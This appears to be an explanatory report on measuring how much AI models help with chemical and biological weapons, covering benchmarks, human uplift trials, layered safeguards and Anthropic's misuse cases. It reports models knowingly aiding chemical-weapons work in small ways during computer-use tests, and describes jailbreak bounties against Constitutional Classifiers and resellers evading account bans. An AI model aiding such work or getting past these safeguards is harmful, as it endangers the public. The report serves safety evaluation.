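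In Anthropic's September 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.1, only one of the three automated tests for known weapons was still reassuring. The model scored 58% on VCT, where Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' 22.1%. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, above the threshold of 0.80. On the third test, which covers evading DNA screening, it met all the criteria for one of ten target pathogens, and Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires all ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically. That is a good reason, but it means none of the three tests can rule out concern.

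Anthropic already assumes that its best models can help people make known weapons. Its harder decision is whether they reach its upper threshold, where they could replace the scarce specialists needed to make a new weapon. To decide, it relies heavily on experts, who work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, partly because it made mistakes that only an expert would catch and rarely produced new ideas.

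*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with that conclusion but objects that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten people. It also criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent check of its chemical and biological findings. Anthropic has newer automated tests for this threshold, including one on designing RNA sequences that it also gave to 57 people. The reviewers estimate that these people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score could be too low. The margin for error may be small, since Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the decision for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 was "much less clear" than for previous models.

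### Epoch AI's criticism and the replies

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests of 2025 did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger. They criticised secrecy, as well as saturation and the neglect of physical obstacles. Many developers described their tests in so little detail that readers had to take the results on trust, even though developers have an incentive to test too little or understate the risk. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they had run such tests.

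Test-makers have responded mainly with harder and more practical tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio aims to test whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, not just whether it knows biology. ABC-Bench is a step in that direction, but SecureBio says that it covers only a small part of what an attacker would need and does not show that AI has definitively made weapons easier to develop. Answering the objection about physical obstacles requires laboratory trials with people.

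Disclosure and comparison have improved somewhat. xAI now publishes results on biological agent tasks, including a 53.5% success rate for Grok 4.6 on a benchmark of biosecurity and monitoring work. That benchmark largely measures defensive usefulness, so the result does not fill the gap that Ho and Berg identified. The Beam comparison is closer to what they wanted because it applies the same misuse-related tests to models from many developers.

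### How much the published reports reveal

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its checklist includes what a test is for, who graded it, which safeguards were on, how well people did and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. The standard covers how well a test is reported, so a bad test could still meet it in full.

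Reed and two colleagues, who all worked on the standard, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. At least one of them met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those in full. No single test met that many. The best-documented test for each model met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

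None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included providing a sample question, full details of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and an account of which results would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. Without a sample question, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's private set of 33 bioweapons questions tested recall or planning. The Gemini report also left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

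The sample was small and the scoring involved judgement, though the team invited the companies to dispute it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Some omissions may protect sensitive information, but publishing the number of questions in a test or the experts' average score would rarely help an attacker.

### The gap in chemistry

Very little of this testing is about chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* lists four tests under "Biological and Chemical", and none has chemistry in its title, as was also the case for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 covers chemical risks in less than a page. All the automated tests in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 assessment were biological, so the chemical part relied on the three experts who disagreed widely.

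Of the benchmarks that Reed and colleagues examined, only the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Google DeepMind used, lists chemistry as a subject. It includes 408 chemistry questions. Ho and Berg thought many of the benchmark's questions resembled a science quiz, and the benchmark as a whole was largely saturated by mid-2025. Public benchmarks therefore offer almost no way to rule out that a model could give serious help with chemical weapons, even if the model has important gaps in its knowledge of chemistry.

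## Controlled trials with people

A model can beat virologists on a test and still be of little use to a beginner, who may ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. Trials with people can reveal this, but few have been run because they are slow and expensive. The largest trials that name their models used models from mid-2025.

### Small early trials

RAND, a US policy research organisation, ran one of the first controlled trials, using models available in the summer of 2023. It randomly assigned small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues, who summarise the study, report no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large in about 64% of such studies. But there were only 15 teams, of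 several types, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the model raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic's May 2025 results for Claude Opus 4 were more worrying. In its trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. This was below Anthropic's fivefold threshold, but it contributed to the decision to activate ASL-3. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, criticise earlier uplift studies for having samples of only 8 to 10 people. In a group that small, one or two unusually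 able participants can change the average a lot.

All three trials graded participants' written answers and did not require them to make anything work. The few studies that put novices in a laboratory had ten participants or fewer.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biology, ran a much larger laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and about half studied a biological subject, so they were better prepared than the general public. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours.

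The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins throughout. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the laboratory's supplies they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked.

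Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to a group with language models and 76 to a group without. Everyone had internet access and had taken a four-hour course in using language models before the assignment. The first group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after their release partway through the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers. Active Site blocked language models for the second group, including the AI summaries in search results. It had registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

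The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with models managed it, and five people without:

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 | 0.192 |
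| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5 (6.6%)** | **4 (5.2%)** | **0.79** | **0.759** |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where they also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models grew the cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was significant (P = 0.025), though the team did not correct for testing several tasks. Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, but did not help more people finish.

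### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, too few for a precise comparison. The ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. It doesn't show that models hinder people, since one more completion in the model group would have made the two groups almost equal.

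The trial was much better at ruling out a large absolute effect. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to about 7 points better. When Active Site planned the trial, it expected completion to rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of nearly 22 points. The results rule out a gain close to that size for these people, tasks and models.

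The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. About 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish for the difference to be significant by the trial's own test.

Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that pools successes on all five tasks and allows for differences in difficulty and personal skill. It estimates that access to the AI model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect was positive. For the three core tasks, the pooled estimate was 1.32, which is higher than the raw ratio of 0.79 because it uses every partial success, not only the nine complete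 ones. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. A modest benefit is still the most plausible reading of the data as a whole.

Most forecasters had expected higher completion rates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came out. The median forecast was 12% completion with the internet alone and 27% with models. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

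The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result, and 30 of the 65 who answered both surveys didn't change their estimate. When asked to suppose that a 2026 repeat with newer models found completion rates of 25% with models and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. They evidently saw the trial as relevant to the risk of an outbreak but far from decisive. That seems right, because the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

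### Wrong advice or missing skills

The usual explanation for the result is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge. Some of Hong and colleagues' observations fit this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

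But the models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies when participants were assembling DNA. Participants with models made their first request for materials sooner, yet the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' transcripts, found that the models were frequently wrong and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

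Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's inexperience as a barrier. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the task depends on careful handling and a trained eye. But fewer than one in eight produced the harmless virus, even with a well-equipped laboratory and eight weeks to try, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle.

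Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show an assistant. But neither the number of images people uploaded nor how much they used the models predicted success at growing cells, so using the models more would probably not have been enough.

If wrong advice held people back, a better model could remove that obstacle without any change in the user, but it would help much less if they lacked manual skill.

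### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the data and evaluation company Scale AI, studied what novices could do on a computer. They used eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT and ABC-Bench, and models from the same period as those Active Site used, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The study had two cohorts. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six of the benchmarks over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so each person served as their own control. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

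The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for controls (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This odds ratio exaggerates the change in average accuracy, which rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology methods.

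Models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with models 42.2%. The novices were apparently discarding good answers, or asking questions in ways that produced worse ones. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. That result is less reliable because some participants had found the full questions posted online.

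Models made no significant difference on one long virology task, perhaps because the team had given every participant the key scientific paper. On the ABC-Bench task about evading DNA screening, neither group scored any points. These results matter because they do not show in the average of 4.16, and because evading screening is closer to misuse than most of the questions are.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards. This figure comes from an AI system's reading of the participants' free-text notes, not from a survey question. It is the share of cases in which the system found no sign of trouble with safeguards, so people who met a refusal and didn't write about it would have counted as having no difficulty. The study's percentages for such behaviours all fit a total of 77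 cases, but it had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once. Some participants also had experience in testing or prompting language models.

The tasks limit what the figure can show. The VCT leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a model has little reason to refuse its questions. When Zhang and colleagues gave the long virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. The study is good evidence that safeguards rarely hinder work on difficult biology questions, but much weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use.

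### Why the two studies differ

The two studies used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain the gap. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If models had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, about 17 people in the model group (23%) would have completed the core tasks, but only four did.

The Scale AI study and the laboratory study defined success very differently. A participant in the Scale AI study could succeed by getting a correct answer from a model and submitting it, and about 80% of participants asked the models directly for answers to key questions. In the laboratory, participants also had to recognise that an answer was correct, carry it out, notice when something had gone wrong, and then do the same for the next step. Mistakes also had more chances to affect the result over three consecutive tasks than in a single question.

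The controls' success rates also differed. Controls in the Scale AI study got only about 5% of answers right, so a model could raise that rate many times over. More than half of Active Site's controls grew their cells successfully, so no model could have doubled that rate. This difference doesn't explain the main outcome of Active Site's study, where the controls' success rate was just as low as in the Scale AI study and the models still made no visible difference.

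*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Professional scientists seem to have had a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

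The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's early trial is consistent with this, since its experts gained more than its students. Active Site found no sign that prior experience changed the effect, but it could check this only for growing cells, and almost everyone in its trial had very little experience. If the people who gain most already have some training, a trial of beginners would understate the danger, which matters for safety thresholds.

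### Amazon's four-domain trial

Gupta and colleagues tested one of Amazon's models before its release, in the only one of these trials to cover chemical weapons. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered. Staff then checked each person's eligibility. People in the chemical and biological groups had to have taken a relevant college course but not finished a major or minor in the field. People in the nuclear group didn't need any relevant courses and could have taken at most two.

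Participants wrote plans for a fictional attacker, and everyone in a domain worked from the same scenario. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Another group planned for one day without the model, and a third planned for one day with it. Gupta and colleagues measured uplift in creating a plan by comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. They measured uplift in revising a plan by comparing each second-day plan with the same person's first-day plan.

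At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether the model had helped. An extra grader joined when the scores were far apart. The experts rated accuracy, completeness and the chance of success for separate stages and for the whole plan.

| Domain | Revised with the model | No model | Model from the start | Total | Material uplift | Assisted plans with expert-level instruction |
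|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical** | 45 | 47 | 45 | 137 | No | 69% |
| **Biological** | 45 | 45 | 49 | 139 | No | 19% |
| **Radiological** | 43 | 42 | 35 | 120 | Yes | 68% |
| **Nuclear** | 45 | 44 | 46 | 135 | No | 26% |

(The groups add up to 531 people, four more than the total of 527 that Gupta and colleagues give.)

Only the radiological domain showed material uplift. In response, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. In repeat tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

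Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. In chemistry, the model did not improve the technical side of the plans, but people who revised a plan with it did better on operational measures, by an amount close to the material threshold. The experts gave the assisted chemical plans an average 11% chance of causing mass casualties, above a threshold that the team had derived from the record of real attempts. The biological figure was 2.6%, below its threshold. These estimates are opinions about plans that nobody carried out. They cover only the assisted plans, so they do not measure uplift.

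A gain counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and large enough both when people created plans and when they revised them. A model that helped people a great deal in writing a plan from scratch but added nothing to an existing one would therefore be found to give "no material uplift", even though an attacker could use it from the start. In at least one domain, the two kinds of help changed significantly in opposite directions.

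The comparison for revised plans has a more basic weakness. People who revised their plans had both a model and a second day to work, and no group had a second day without a model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The chemical group's operational gain appeared only in this comparison, so it could be partly or wholly an effect of the second day. A group that revised its plans with a search engine instead of a model would have shown how much the extra time contributed.

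Sample size is another limit. By the usual formula, the smallest difference that the chemical and biological comparisons for new plans could reliably detect was about half a standard deviation, conventionally called a medium effect. Gupta and colleagues also corrected for testing many measures, so the difference would have had to be larger. Their trial was several times bigger than Anthropic's, but it could still have missed a modest effect in either domain.

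Uplift also varies among trials that involve no laboratory work. Amazon's participants worked entirely on paper and screens, as Zhang and colleagues' did, but showed no material uplift in biology, while Anthropic's plan-writing trial found a 2.5-fold increase. Differences between the models may explain much of this, since Amazon used a different model, which Gupta and colleagues do not identify. The grading may matter too. A benchmark question has a definite right answer that a model can supply, whereas a long plan can contain many correct statements and still fail as a whole. Results on a screen can evidently vary as much as results from different settings, so 4.16 is not a reliable general figure for uplift on a computer.

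### How far the results apply to the models of late 2026

Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier. They expect people to get better at using models, and other developers to build tools that make the models more useful in the laboratory. The models have also improved: o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT in April 2025, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026.

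The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis is the most relevant evidence because it deals with the advice novices needed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their main example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and method, while a 2026 model got both right. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem for novices in the 2025 trial, its results probably understate what a novice could do today.

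The trial's results put a rough limit on how much participants could have gained from better advice about DNA. Only 14 of the 77 people with models produced the harmless virus, one of the three core tasks. Even if all 14 had also assembled the DNA correctly, completion would have risen from 5.2% to no more than 18%. To raise completion further, a newer model would also have to help with the other tasks, which depend more on handling and observation. It might do so by interpreting photographs of a failing experiment, for instance. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of a related skill, with 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw laboratory data. But the models work alone, so the test can't show whether a novice would ask for that help or manage to act on it.

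After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters expected slow progress. They predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The same forecasters had greatly overestimated models in 2025 and may now have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues themselves point out that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. No one appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with late-2026 models, which would test the forecast directly.

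The newer trials test experts on planning. Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In its 2026 trials for Claude Mythos Preview, experts scored 0.64 with models and 0.37 without, a significant difference, though the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. These results are more relevant to Anthropic's upper threshold, which concerns skilled teams, than to the danger from novices. It is unknown whether the experts' better plans would lead to more success in a laboratory, because performance on written tasks can be a poor guide to laboratory performance, as the 2025 benchmark scores were to the Active Site result.

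More laboratory trials would help, but they take far longer than the time between model releases. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the Active Site trial occupied four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million. One of METR's researchers was a senior author of that study. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR considers the shortage of people who can run such trials well a bigger obstacle than money, since the LAB-Bench benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million. It considers trials with expert teams harder still, because skilled participants are difficult to recruit and success at novel work is difficult to define.

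METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model. A developer could then release a model based on the quicker tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial revealed a problem. This is a sensible compromise for models that a company runs on its own servers, but it would not work for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies or add safeguards to them.

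## How safeguards work and what they catch and miss in use

METR assumes in its proposal that a developer can tighten its safeguards at short notice. A company that runs a model on its own servers has several it could adjust. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. These safeguards rely on different information and produce different kinds of errors.

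### One request through the layers

Access control applies before a user can ask a chatbot a detailed question about a dangerous virus. The developer knows account details such as the country, the payment method and sometimes the user's employer. It can use these to turn away users in some countries or to reserve certain capabilities for vetted laboratories. These checks miss users with convincing false identities and also block honest scientists in excluded countries.

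An input classifier scans the question before the model starts to answer. It has almost no information about the sender, so it tends to block harmless questions that sound dangerous and let through dangerous ones that sound routine.

If the question gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse it. The model is usually much larger and better at working out what a conversation is about. But a jailbreak acts on the model directly, and training that makes it refuse in an ordinary chat may not carry over to other kinds of work.

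While the model writes, an output classifier scans the answer and can cut it off partway. This catches some harmful answers to innocent-looking questions, because the classifier checks the answer itself. It does worse with text that is useful for ordinary laboratory work but could also help the rare person who wants to make a weapon.

Account review comes last, perhaps hours or weeks after the user has received the model's answers. Software and staff go through stored conversations and may notice that fifty routine-looking questions, possibly from several accounts, add up to a worrying project. But reviewers need records, which the developer may have promised a business customer not to keep. If reviewers ban an account, its owner can try to open another.

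Several imperfect layers can still make a strong defence. If the model and the classifiers would each stop 90% of dangerous requests on their own, and they fail independently, only 1% get through. If every request that gets past the model also gets past the classifiers, 10% get through and the classifiers add no protection. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the layers failed separately, since the classifiers blocked the requests that one variant of the model had stopped refusing. Adding layers also adds false blocks, so two layers that each stop 0.1% of harmless requests will together stop up to 0.2%.

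A determined user can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Account review is the best protection against this, because a hundred blocked questions from one account are much easier to notice than one.

### The safety margin

A classifier gives each request or answer a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the classifier blocks it. A stricter setting blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the benign and low-risk requests it blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic explained the term with examples from cybersecurity, where it gave Fable 5 a larger margin than earlier models, but the same trade-off applies to biology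 and chemistry.

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent people. Suppose that one request in a million is dangerous and that the classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it blocks about 1,000 harmless ones and at most one dangerous one, so a user whose request is blocked is almost certainly innocent. A single block is therefore poor grounds for banning a user, and even poorer grounds for reporting them to the police.

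Now suppose that the developer widens the margin, so that the classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests instead of 90% but blocks 0.5% of harmless ones instead of 0.1%. Out of a billion requests, 1,000 are dangerous:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous requests that get through** | 100 | 10 |
| **Harmless requests blocked** | 1 million | 5 million |

The wider margin stops 90 more dangerous requests and 4 million more harmless ones, or about 44,000 harmless requests for each extra dangerous one. Blocking that many harmless requests would be absurd if the danger were a stolen password, but it might be justified if one of the 90 could lead to an epidemic.

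An overall rate of false blocks also doesn't show which users are affected. People who ask for recipes or help with spreadsheets will rarely trigger a biological classifier. If 1% of all requests concern biology and all the false blocks fall on them, an overall rate of 0.1% means the classifier wrongly blocks one biology request in ten. A developer could truthfully call its false blocks negligible while virologists found the product nearly unusable.

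Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "abruptly disabled" after US gov. ban* explains that Fable 5 passes queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher whose harmless query is caught then gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so a wide safety margin is less disruptive. The safety of this arrangement depends on how capable the weaker model is on those topics.

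### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic calls its classifiers for CBRN weapons Constitutional Classifiers. The constitution is a written list of the kinds of content to block and allow. Language models generate example conversations from the list, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. Anthropic can respond to a new concern by changing the list and retraining the classifiers.

The first version, from early 2025, had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of it, and participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of combined effort. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

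Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, made three main changes. The first was an "exchange classifier", which examines the answer together with the question, since text that looks harmless alone may look harmful in context. It needed about 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers. The second was to screen everything with a lighter classifier and pass only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing but doesn't bother the user, so that stage can be set to flag exchanges more readily.

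The third change was to add probes. A probe is a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it writes, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. The final system screens all traffic with a probe, then uses a probe combined with a separate classifier to check whatever the first stage flags.

The team tested each version by offering bounties to people who could get it to give detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. An AI grader compared the answers with those of an unprotected model. The team called a jailbreak high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's on more than five of the questions.

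| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Approximate cost (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate input and output classifiers** | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 1 |
| **Exchange classifier** | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| **Two stages** | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.28 |
| **Two stages with probes** | – | – | Lowest of the four | 0.04 |

The clearest result is the lower cost. If the original classifiers added 23% to the cost of running a model, the final ones would add about 1%. The block rate on real traffic also fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The team measured the new rate by running the system on live traffic without letting it block anything.

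The gain in robustness is less certain. The exchange classifier had about half the original's rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but the comparison rests on 13 cases against two. If the two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But at the 2025 rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would have about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours.

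The 3,700 hours include time spent by everyone who failed, so they don't measure how long a skilled attacker needs. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design, four jailbreaks drew out answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. The only jailbreak that did this against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

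A jailbreak can weaken a model's abilities as well as its safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two jailbreaks, and its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get worse advice than the unprotected model would give. But the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

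### When the model helps knowingly

Classifiers matter most when the model itself fails to refuse. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report assesses the harm its models might cause through their own actions. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quotes the report's finding that, in some tests where they operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both "showed elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" and sometimes knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways".

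The word "knowingly" is the most troubling part, because the models apparently recognised what the work was for and helped anyway. If they had failed to recognise its purpose, training them to spot warning signs might fix the problem. One possible reason they helped is that a computer task consists of many small steps, such as opening a file or filling in a form, and refusal training that relies mostly on conversations may not cover those steps well.

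The tests had no baseline, so the finding is not evidence of uplift. It also doesn't show whether the classifiers on the public product would have intervened. Axios adds that the assessment dealt largely with what models do without malicious instructions, although a test of misuse presumably had someone playing the malicious user. Anthropic designed and ran these tests itself. Outsiders could build similar tests for the same models but couldn't repeat Anthropic's without its test materials. The finding is probably sound, because the company had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing result, but "small" is Anthropic's own judgement.

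### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what real users did, rather than how models behaved in tests. It covers several kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of its platform's potential misuse for biological weapons.

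| Research | Models used | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhancing the chikungunya virus** | Not stated | Blocked the grant application |
| **Adapting bird flu to mammals** | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Let the work proceed on these weaker models |
| **Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox** | Claude Opus 5 | Let it through |
| **Designing molecules based on venoms** | Not stated | Let most of it through, by design |
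| **Redesigning toxins** | Not stated | Let most of it through, by design |

In the chikungunya case, the layers worked together at first. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The stated researchers were civilians, but the work was planned for a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a reseller platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and government authorities.

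The operator returned within days. The platform then began sending biology questions to more permissive models from other companies, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. Claude also gave editorial help with later papers or reports from the same chikungunya research. Anthropic's classifier had worked as intended on the original request, but the scientists could take their questions to other models and use Claude for the parts that didn't trigger it.

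Anthropic treats the bird flu case as a success for the classifiers. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on its weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. Anthropic concludes that safeguards on the stronger models forced the researcher onto weaker ones. This is plausible, but the account of the case includes no blocked attempts on a stronger model, and the researcher may have chosen the weaker ones for another reason, such as price.

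The orthopoxvirus case is harder to count as a success. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers let it through because the research had a legitimate stated aim of weakening the virus. Anthropic acknowledges that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen such a virus. An expert could have written the application without Claude, so the clearest benefit was speed. Much work also remains between a grant application and a finished experiment.

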